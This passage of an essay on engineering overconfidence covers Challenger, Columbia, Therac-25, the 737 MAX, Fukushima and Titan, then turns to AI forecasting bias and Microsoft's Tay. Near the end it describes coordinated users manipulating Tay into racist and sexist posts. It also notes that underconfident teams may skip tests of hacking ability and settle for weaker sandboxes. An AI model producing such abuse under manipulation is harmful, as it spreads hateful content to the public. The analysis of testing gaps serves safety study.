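The 1984 calculation left a margin of only about 5%, and the following year a ring in a joint at the rocket's nozzle lost almost twice as much material as the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that the failure should also have made NASA doubt its calculation for the joints between the cases. Mulloy replied that a weak leak test had let a bad ring through and that NASA had since strengthened the test.

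The stronger leak test caused damage of its own. Technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they held. At low pressure the putty could hide a leak, but at high pressure the air blew holes in the putty, and these holes focused hot gas onto the ring during flight. NASA found damage in only one joint between cases on the first nine flights. After it raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, it found such damage on more than half of flights. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect, but they wanted to be certain that the rings were in place.

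In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned his vice president that the joint could fail and kill people. That October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" Thiokol nevertheless asked NASA in December to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Marshall wanted old problems off the list, and Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the commission that he did so because he was asked to.

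### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted a temperature of 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. The coldest launch so far, in January 1985, had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had turned the grease behind the first ring black. Cold rubber is slow to spring back, and when the joint opened during a launch, the ring would have less than a second to regain contact with the metal. Thiokol had tested the effect of temperature by squeezing a ring between two plates and then moving the plates apart, as the joint would do. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

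That evening, Thiokol's engineers presented this evidence to NASA in a long teleconference, which the commission reconstructed from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. George Hardy, another Marshall manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

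Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not do it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved the seals would fail, because most of the joints, five in all, held even on *Challenger*'s last flight.

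The officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass it up the chain of command. Mulloy thought the issue belonged at his own level of management and that Thiokol had resolved it. The launch director told the commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

### The flights left out of the comparison

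During the teleconference, somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so perhaps cold was not the cause. A statistical mistake made this objection look stronger than it was. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, who published their analysis in 1989, explain the mistake in a passage reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*. The participants looked only at the seven flights with damage to the joints between cases, which flew at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious trend. They ignored the flights without damage because they thought those flights contained no information about temperature. The commission blamed the managers, not the engineers, for this comparison.

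Once the undamaged flights are included, the pattern is clear:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be less than a half-percent chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. Choosing the temperature cutoff after seeing the data exaggerates the pattern a little, but the bench tests had already shown why cold would matter.

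Dalal and his colleagues used the full record to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the joint temperature when *Challenger* launched, and about 2% at 60°F. These estimates are rough, since no shuttle had launched within 20 degrees of 31°F and the results depend on how the researchers extended the trend. The engineers had reached the right recommendation without these estimates. But when NASA asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he had none of those that the full record would have provided.

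### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and management at about 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

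NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011 and lost two, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right. Two accidents are too few to determine the true rate precisely, and NASA also changed the shuttle during the programme. The losses are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 550, but even the lowest rate in that range is far higher than the managers' estimate.

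Feynman relied on NASA documents and interviews, some of them informal, so he did not properly survey either group. Engineers also disagreed. For the main engines alone, those at the manufacturer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, while those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300.

The managers also ignored the record of other rockets when they set their figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets carried no people, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". This answer is the closest thing to hubris in the case, because the officials treated NASA's crewed flights as exempt from the record of similar machines. IEEE Spectrum's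 *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything".

Feynman found the same weakening of standards in the main engines. America's aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, NASA began to count only a completely broken blade as a failure. By that definition no engine had failed, and NASA treated the cracks as a maintenance problem. Feynman conceded that this might be reasonable, since cracks take time to grow, but he doubted that NASA knew how fast they grew.

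Richard Feynman admired the way NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would. NASA treated any error the group found as very serious, and there had been only about six. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they thought them unnecessary so late in the programme.

Feynman did not decide whether the managers believed their own figure. They may have been sincere but overconfident, and badly out of touch with their engineers, or they may have knowingly exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding.

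### How people came to accept the damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research on *Challenger* expecting to find misconduct. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded instead that people had largely followed NASA's rules and had sincerely believed that the joint was an acceptable risk. For example, a launch constraint was waived six times, but NASA had a formal procedure for waivers. The commission was more critical of the managers and, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, believed that they knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

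In what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, people come to accept a departure from the expected as safe because no disaster has followed it. The booster team repeatedly found a sign of danger, formally recognised that the risk had grown, analysed the evidence, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Each safe return then gave the team another reason to accept the damage next time.

Each decision can look reasonable compared with the one before it. Suppose a team always accepts damage up to 20% worse than the worst it has already accepted. After ten such decisions, it will accept damage about six times as bad as at the start, although nobody approved a large change. The team now compares damage with what has survived so far instead of with the original design, which in NASA's case allowed for no erosion. NASA's reporting system made this worse because it tracked only problems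 outside previous experience, so erosion no longer counted as an anomaly once it had happened often enough.

Warnings also grew weaker as they moved up the organisation. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol's 18-page analysis raised temperature as a concern, but NASA's top-level review received a one-page chart that did not mention it. Vaughan called this structural secrecy, because the organisation's ordinary procedures hid information without anyone needing to conceal it. *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies her ideas to AI, treats *Challenger* as a failure to combine knowledge that different teams already had.

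Even the engineers who opposed the launch had accepted some of the damage. Boisjoly told the commission that bench tests had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in normal conditions. He objected on 27 January because the shuttle had not flown in such cold before. Managers' arrogance does not easily explain why he had accepted the damage earlier.

The commission's evidence does not entirely support Vaughan's view that people followed the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but Marshall did not do so for the O-rings. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation in order to accommodate a major customer. These findings suggest that commercial pressure and poor communication contributed to the decision to launch, but not that anyone launched the shuttle expecting it to explode.

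### Columbia and the lesson of Challenger

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, on 1 February 2003, along with its crew of seven. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. As *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found a history much like that of the O-rings. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, yet the tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. Every shuttle hit by foam had landed safely, and NASA came to treat the damage mainly as a maintenance matter between flights. In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers ordered a study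 but did not ground the fleet, and they allowed it to finish after *Columbia*'s launch.

In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell recalls talking in 1988 with NASA's head of mission safety and with astronauts, who were concerned about the tiles that protected the shuttle during re-entry. The foam that fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003 hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, not the tiles, so studying the tiles alone would not have been enough.

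While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. The board counted three requests, and managers did not follow through on any of them. Managers asked whether the pictures were a formal requirement, but the engineers needed them to show how serious the damage was. The board noted that engineers once again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. Meanwhile, analysts estimated the damage with a model based on tests of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. After the accident, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

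Pictures of the damage might have saved the crew. The board judged that if NASA had recognised the damage early enough, it could have attempted a difficult and risky rescue with another shuttle, *Atlantis*.

The board concluded that the organisational causes of the accident lay in the shuttle programme's history and culture, and that this culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. *Columbia* therefore seems to strongly support Vaughan's theory, though it was not a fully independent test, because Vaughan testified to the board and helped write its chapter comparing the two accidents. But the foam record and the refused requests come from NASA's own documents, and they are strong evidence of NASA's failings even without her theory.

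### Why the reforms decayed

After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the booster joint, and the new joint did not cause another accident. NASA also introduced a method for ranking the most dangerous ways shuttle parts could fail. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit considered this a significant step forward, despite some concerns. Boisjoly argued in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that NASA and Thiokol had still not rethought risk adequately.

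The organisational reforms did not last as well as the redesigned joint. The Rogers Commission had asked for an independent safety office with authority over the whole programme. NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters, but the *Columbia* board found that safety staff elsewhere still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. NASA also moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters so that no single centre could keep serious problems to itself, but it moved control back to one centre in 1996 to save money.

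The shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before *Columbia*, and its workforce shrank by a similar proportion. NASA handed more of the daily work to a contractor and cut the number of inspections by its own staff. Managers were also trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for a major part of the International Space Station, which gave them a reason to keep flying despite the foam problem.

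NASA had completed 87 flights without losing a shuttle since *Challenger*, which made these cuts easier to defend. Safety staff found it hard to justify spending money on dangers that seemed to have gone away. But if the risk of losing a shuttle was still 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 42% chance of completing those 87 flights without a loss.

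## What did confident designers and their regulators miss in medicine, aviation, nuclear power and deep-sea diving?

Like NASA, a maker of radiation machines, an aircraft manufacturer, a power company and a small submersible firm trusted a design more than the evidence justified. In each case, somebody had questioned the part that failed before the disaster happened. These cases are famous because they ended badly, so the warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. The cases also differ in how far the people in charge believed their own safety claims.

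### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died from the overdose or its complications. No official body ever investigated the accidents, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which draws on lawsuits and government files. Leveson and Turner could not get details of how AECL developed the software, so the evidence of what its engineers believed is mostly letters and testimony.

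The machine worked in two modes. For shallow tumours, it used a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over a safe area. For deeper ones, it fired the electrons at a metal target to make X-rays, which then passed through a filter. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine fired the stronger beam without the target and filter in the way, it could kill the patient.

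An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks that prevented this. AECL did not duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, adapting code from older machines.

The old code seemed to have a good safety record partly because the Therac-20's hardware caught its mistakes. AECL kept the code for the Therac-25 but removed that hardware. Frank Borger, a physicist at a Chicago teaching centre, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. After two patients in Texas received overdoses from a Therac-25, he traced the blown fuses to the same software error. The students made unusual typing mistakes, the software set the machine up wrongly, and the protective circuits shut it down.

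AECL's March 1983 safety analysis used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They counted only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random electrical disturbance. On that basis, they put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$, or one in 100 billion, and the chance of it selecting the wrong mode at $4 \times 10^{-9}$, but they didn't justify either number.

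A rough check shows how far off these figures were. AECL installed only eleven machines, which almost certainly gave fewer than a million treatments between them by January 1987, and ran for less than a million hours. Even with a million of either, six overdoses would be a rate of

$$\frac{6}{10^6} = 6 \times 10^{-6},$$

which is 1,500 times the larger of AECL's two figures. The comparison is loose, because the overdoses do not exactly match AECL's categories. But a better estimate of hardware faults would not have closed the gap, since the analysts had excluded the thing that went wrong.

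The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later AECL's engineers said it could not. The physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 rads in a normal treatment.

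Seven weeks later, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped and indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and kept pressing it each time the machine stopped, until it no longer accepted the command. The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It changed the design and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least "five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. It also told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause.

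This claim helped to hide the next overdose from the hospital staff, who were best placed to discover it. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered whether her chemotherapy was the cause and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They did not believe the machine was responsible, partly because AECL had told them how much safer it had become. When they asked, AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. AECL already knew about the Hamilton overdose, and the patient in Marietta had sued the company.

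In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, felt a jolt of heat during treatment and started to get up from the table. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Her screen showed that he had received far too little radiation, so she turned the beam on again. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, and one of them reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April, and four days later it gave another man a fatal overdose.

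Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. The overdose occurred when she corrected a typing mistake and returned to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. AECL had said the software had 2,700 hours of testing, but its quality manager later explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

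After the Hamilton overdose, an outside consultant recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one in November 1985, and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL still had not fitted one a year later, when a different software error caused the sixth overdose. AECL announced the device the following month.

Leveson and Turner list overconfidence in the software and in the risk assessments among the causes. Cost may also have mattered. They note that companies drop hardware safeguards either because they think the safeguards aren't worth the expense or because they trust software more, and nobody knows how AECL weighed the two. AECL's repeated denials suggest that it really did trust the software, but a company facing a lawsuit also has a reason to deny that its product hurt anyone.

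### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS relied on the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down.

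Boeing was confident that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure as a familiar fault and correct it within about four seconds. This assumption supported several decisions. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, which made it easier to justify using a single sensor. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and argued that pilots moving from the older 737 did not need simulator training. If pilots reacted more slowly than Boeing expected, all of these decisions would be mistakes.

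Boeing had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly to an unwanted MCAS activation. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. This was a good reason to test more pilots, though one slow response could not establish how most would react. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's later tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The Lion Air pilots had to diagnose the fault amid these alarms, while MCAS activated more than 20 times.

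A different crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the others which switches would cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The flight was weak evidence for Boeing that pilots could handle the failure, because the solution came from a pilot with no other duties. The captain did not mention the switches in his maintenance report, so the next crew did not know about them.

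According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing also argued to regulators that the function had already worked on a military tanker, the KC-46. The tanker's version compared readings from two sensors, so its good record did not show that a version using one sensor was safe. AECL had made much the same mistake when it relied on the record of its older software.

Warnings also came from inside Boeing. In 2015, an engineer there asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS misbehave. According to AirInsight's (2020) summary, the congressional investigation found that Boeing dismissed its employees' concerns about MCAS or addressed them inadequately.

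Boeing was under strong commercial pressure because it was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. In 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the US Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS.

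People who are certain that a system is harmless have less reason to hide it from a regulator, but they may still hide it to avoid training costs. Boeing's staff may have thought the training was an expensive formality because they trusted pilots to cope. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) also reports that the aircraft's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it, which looks more like poor communication than arrogance or deceit.

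JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment among the main factors identified in the committee's report. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it does not represent a bipartisan view. Overconfidence best fits the faulty assumptions and does little to explain the production pressure or the concealment.

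### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast. Diesel generators started as intended, but a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded most of them and the equipment that distributed their power. Without adequate cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

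An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear accident was man-made. It found that the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and its regulators could and should have foreseen and prevented it. TEPCO had said that nobody could have anticipated such a large tsunami.

TEPCO originally designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and later raised this to about 6 metres. The reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. In 2002, a government panel of earthquake experts warned that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that such a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Their managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method further, and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO reported the figure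 to the regulator four days before the disaster in March 2011.

TEPCO's managers had some reason to doubt the estimate. Historical records contained no earthquake of the assumed kind directly off Fukushima, and other experts disagreed with the 2002 warning. In 2019, a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, finding that the warning had not been reliable enough to require them to shut the plant down. But TEPCO could have kept the plant open and made the generator rooms watertight or put a spare generator on higher ground. Even a one-in-ten chance that the estimate was right would have been good reason to do so. According to the parliamentary commission, TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching ground level could cut off all the plant's electricity.

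TEPCO's confidence was part of a wider belief, which Japanese critics call the "safety myth", that a severe nuclear accident would not happen in Japan. Because of this belief, the industry was not expected to prepare for one. Under official guidelines, operators did not have to plan for a long loss of power, because they could expect to restore it quickly. Regulators also left the measures for dealing with a severe accident largely voluntary. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States ordered its nuclear plants to prepare for losing large parts of their equipment. Japan's regulator learned about these measures but did not tell TEPCO. The commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

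TEPCO also had a financial reason to keep believing the myth that its plants were safe enough. If it had admitted that they needed better defences, opponents could have used the admission in court or demanded that it close reactors until the work was done. The commission found that TEPCO had worried about this. It is hard to say how much the financial reason contributed to the company's belief.

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the commission, partly blamed Japanese culture, including what he called insularity and a reluctance to question authority. But national culture does not explain why another Japanese company, Tohoku Electric, prepared for a high tsunami when Fukushima Daiichi's operator did not. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa nuclear plant almost 15 metres above the sea. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami of similar height, but all three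 of its reactors shut down safely.

### The Titan submersible

The *Titan* was a small submersible that carried paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, at a depth of about 3,800 metres. It imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard. The pilot, Stockton Rush, was also the chief executive of OceanGate, the company that operated the submersible.

Most deep-diving submersibles have hulls of steel or titanium. OceanGate made the *Titan*'s hull by gluing titanium ends to a tube of carbon fibre, which is lighter but can develop hidden damage as its layers separate. Operators normally ask a classification society, an independent body of marine engineers, to check a vessel's design and inspect it regularly, but the *Titan* was not classed, registered or certified by anyone.

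OceanGate publicly defended this choice in 2019, arguing that most accidents come from operators' mistakes, which classification does little to prevent, and that explaining every new idea to outside inspectors would slow innovation. The first point has some merit, but operators' mistakes may cause most accidents because inspectors have already removed the worst designs. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) credits the established rules with contributing to a strong safety record for commercial submersibles. That record did not apply to OceanGate's hull, because the hull was made of a different material and the company had avoided the checks.

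Rush believed OceanGate had a substitute for inspection. Sensors on the hull monitored it for cracking sounds and measured how much it deformed under pressure, and he expected them to warn the pilot in time to return to the surface. The system could work only if the hull weakened gradually and somebody studied the readings.

There were warning signs before the *Titan*'s hull failed on dive 88. At the end of dive 80, in July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang, and the strain readings changed on later dives. OceanGate did not investigate properly. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) states that the company took no action on the data, did no preventative maintenance, and did not store the submersible properly over the winter. OceanGate had trusted its monitoring system in place of outside inspection, but it kept diving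 after the system produced a worrying result.

The National Transportation Safety Board also found that OceanGate had not tested the *Titan* adequately and did not know how durable it was, according to the Associated Press' *Faulty engineering led to implosion of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage* (2025).

People inside and outside OceanGate had objected years earlier. In 2018, David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, wrote a report criticising the first hull. The company fired him, and he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles whistleblower retaliation complaints. That year, dozens of people from the submersible industry also signed a letter warning that OceanGate's approach could end in disaster. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate used firings and threats of firing to discourage employees and contractors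 from raising safety concerns.

OceanGate took its first hull out of service after damage appeared, and built a second one. But the second hull used the same basic design, and still nobody independent approved it.

OceanGate was also short of money, and the Coast Guard lists financial shortfalls and customers' expectations among the contributing causes. A lack of money can explain why the company skipped maintenance and kept its schedule, but it doesn't explain well why Rush got into the submersible himself. He may have exaggerated when he presented the *Titan* to customers as practically indestructible, but he is unlikely to have piloted it if he had expected the hull to fail.

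### Regulators that relied on the companies

An independent regulator can correct a company's overconfidence only if some of its knowledge comes from outside the company. In three of these cases, the regulator got much of its information, labour or expertise from the company it was supposed to check.

The FDA depended on AECL for information. AECL only had to show that the Therac-25 was substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, not prove from scratch that it was safe. This was a weak test for a machine that lacked some of its predecessor's safeguards. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries, but hospitals did not, so the FDA did not hear about the Marietta overdose until after the accidents in Tyler.

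Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do certification work on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them. But the manufacturer pays them and decides their promotions. Four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of such representatives at Boeing, 39% of respondents said they had experienced or seen undue pressure.

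The FAA continued to depend on Boeing after the first MAX crash, a Lion Air flight. In a risk analysis after the accident, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about three months later. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

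Japan's nuclear regulator depended on the power companies for expertise. Its officials moved regularly between government posts, so few of them knew as much about reactors as the engineers they supervised. The regulator was also part of the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. In the early 1990s, officials at a separate safety commission asked power companies to draft the justification for not preparing for a long blackout. The Japanese parliament's investigators called the relationship between regulators and power companies regulatory capture.

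A regulator that relies on a company in this way will probably share the company's wrong assumptions, but the company and its customers may still treat the regulator's approval as independent confirmation.

No regulator was responsible for approving the *Titan* before it dived. OceanGate exploited gaps in the rules, including special allowances for scientific vessels. The Coast Guard concluded that the government missed a chance to intervene in 2018 because OSHA did not investigate Lochridge's complaint promptly and the two agencies communicated poorly.

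A regulator can be useful without knowing more than the company. The FDA had little experience with medical software, but after the Tyler accidents it repeatedly rejected AECL's plans because they lacked detail. One reviewer noticed that AECL's test results, as written, showed that a repair did not work. AECL answered that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. The FDA could not find every error in the code and did not try to, but it eventually insisted on hardware that would protect patients even if the software failed.

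### Which failures came from overconfidence?

The table separates evidence that people trusted a design too much from evidence that they were trying to save time or money.

| Case | Evidence of overconfidence | Evidence of cost or schedule pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Left software errors out of the risk analysis; repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible | Possible saving from omitting hardware safeguards, but no record of the decision |
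| Boeing 737 MAX | Kept assuming a quick response from pilots after a simulator test had suggested otherwise | Competition with Airbus; discount owed to Southwest if pilots needed simulator training; concealment from the FAA |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Belief that a severe accident would not happen in Japan; no interim defences after the 15.7-metre estimate | Fear that admitting a risk would lead to lawsuits and reactor closures |
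| *Titan* | Refused outside classification; kept diving after abnormal hull readings; chief executive piloted the vessel | Financial shortfalls; customers waiting to dive |

The *Titan* is the clearest case of hubris. Rush knew what other submersible operators did to stay safe, and many of them told him he should do the same, but he decided that his company was exempt because it was so innovative. He also risked his own life on that judgement. Fukushima is the second clearest case, because the belief that Japan was safe from severe accidents also treated Japan as an exception. But that belief spared TEPCO expensive changes, and its executives were not risking their own lives.

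AECL was badly overconfident, but there is little sign that it thought itself exempt from lessons that applied to others. Leveson and Turner consider its mistakes fairly common among companies building safety-critical systems at the time.

The 737 MAX is the weakest example of overconfidence. Boeing was too sure of how pilots would react, but its employees' efforts to play down MCAS suggest that they took the regulator's rules seriously and wanted to avoid the cost of meeting them. A less confident Boeing might have tested more pilots in the simulator, but it would still have owed Southwest $1 million per aircraft if the tests had shown that pilots needed training.

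## What did AI projects overlook before 2026?

AI researchers have been confidently wrong about their own machines since the field began, and their early predictions were far too optimistic. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match 39 years later. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from that.

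Simon had seen successes, including a program that proved theorems in logic. But such programs searched through possible steps, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each step, a three-step problem has 1,000 possible paths and a ten-step problem has ten billion, so success on small problems was poor evidence that the programs could solve large ones.

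Experts have recently underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others who make numerical forecasts about AI. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

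This result alone would be weak evidence, because 33% was only five problems out of 15, and earlier models had together already solved three of the 15. But the institute had found the same bias on three other tests in 2025, and found it again the next spring, when the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI model could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The length of a task is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model from Anthropic had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

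These forecasts missed in one direction, but that doesn't show that each expert's range was too narrow, since someone can give a low central guess with a wide range around it. The panel also wasn't a sample of frontier developers, who may have forecast their own models better.

If developers do share this bias, some dangers will go untested. No company can test for everything, so it concentrates on what it thinks a model might manage. A team that is sure its next model cannot carry out a long hacking task has little reason to spend a month building a test for one, and it may settle for a weaker sandbox. A team soon finds out if it has overestimated its model, because the model fails, but it may not discover that it has underestimated the model until the model does something nobody tested for. Underestimating a model in this way is still overconfidence, because the team was too sure of the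 model's limits.

### Tay and its friendly testers

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Tay learned from its conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Fortune (2016) reported that pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had started offensive conversations with it.

Before launching Tay, Microsoft built in filters, studied how diverse groups of users got on with it, and stress-tested it, according to an apology by Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, reproduced in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025). But Lee wrote that the stress tests were designed "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Microsoft opened Tay to the public once the team felt comfortable with the results.

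Microsoft tested its chatbot Tay in user studies before releasing it on Twitter. Participants in such studies mostly want the product to work, or at least have no reason to sabotage it, but some Twitter users worked together to sabotage Tay. Microsoft had also done well with a similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, but with a different public on a different network.

Lee said that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Fortune noted that he did not explain what the oversight was. No internal objection seems to have become public, so it is hard to say whether anyone at the company foresaw the problem.

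### Uber's test car in Tempe

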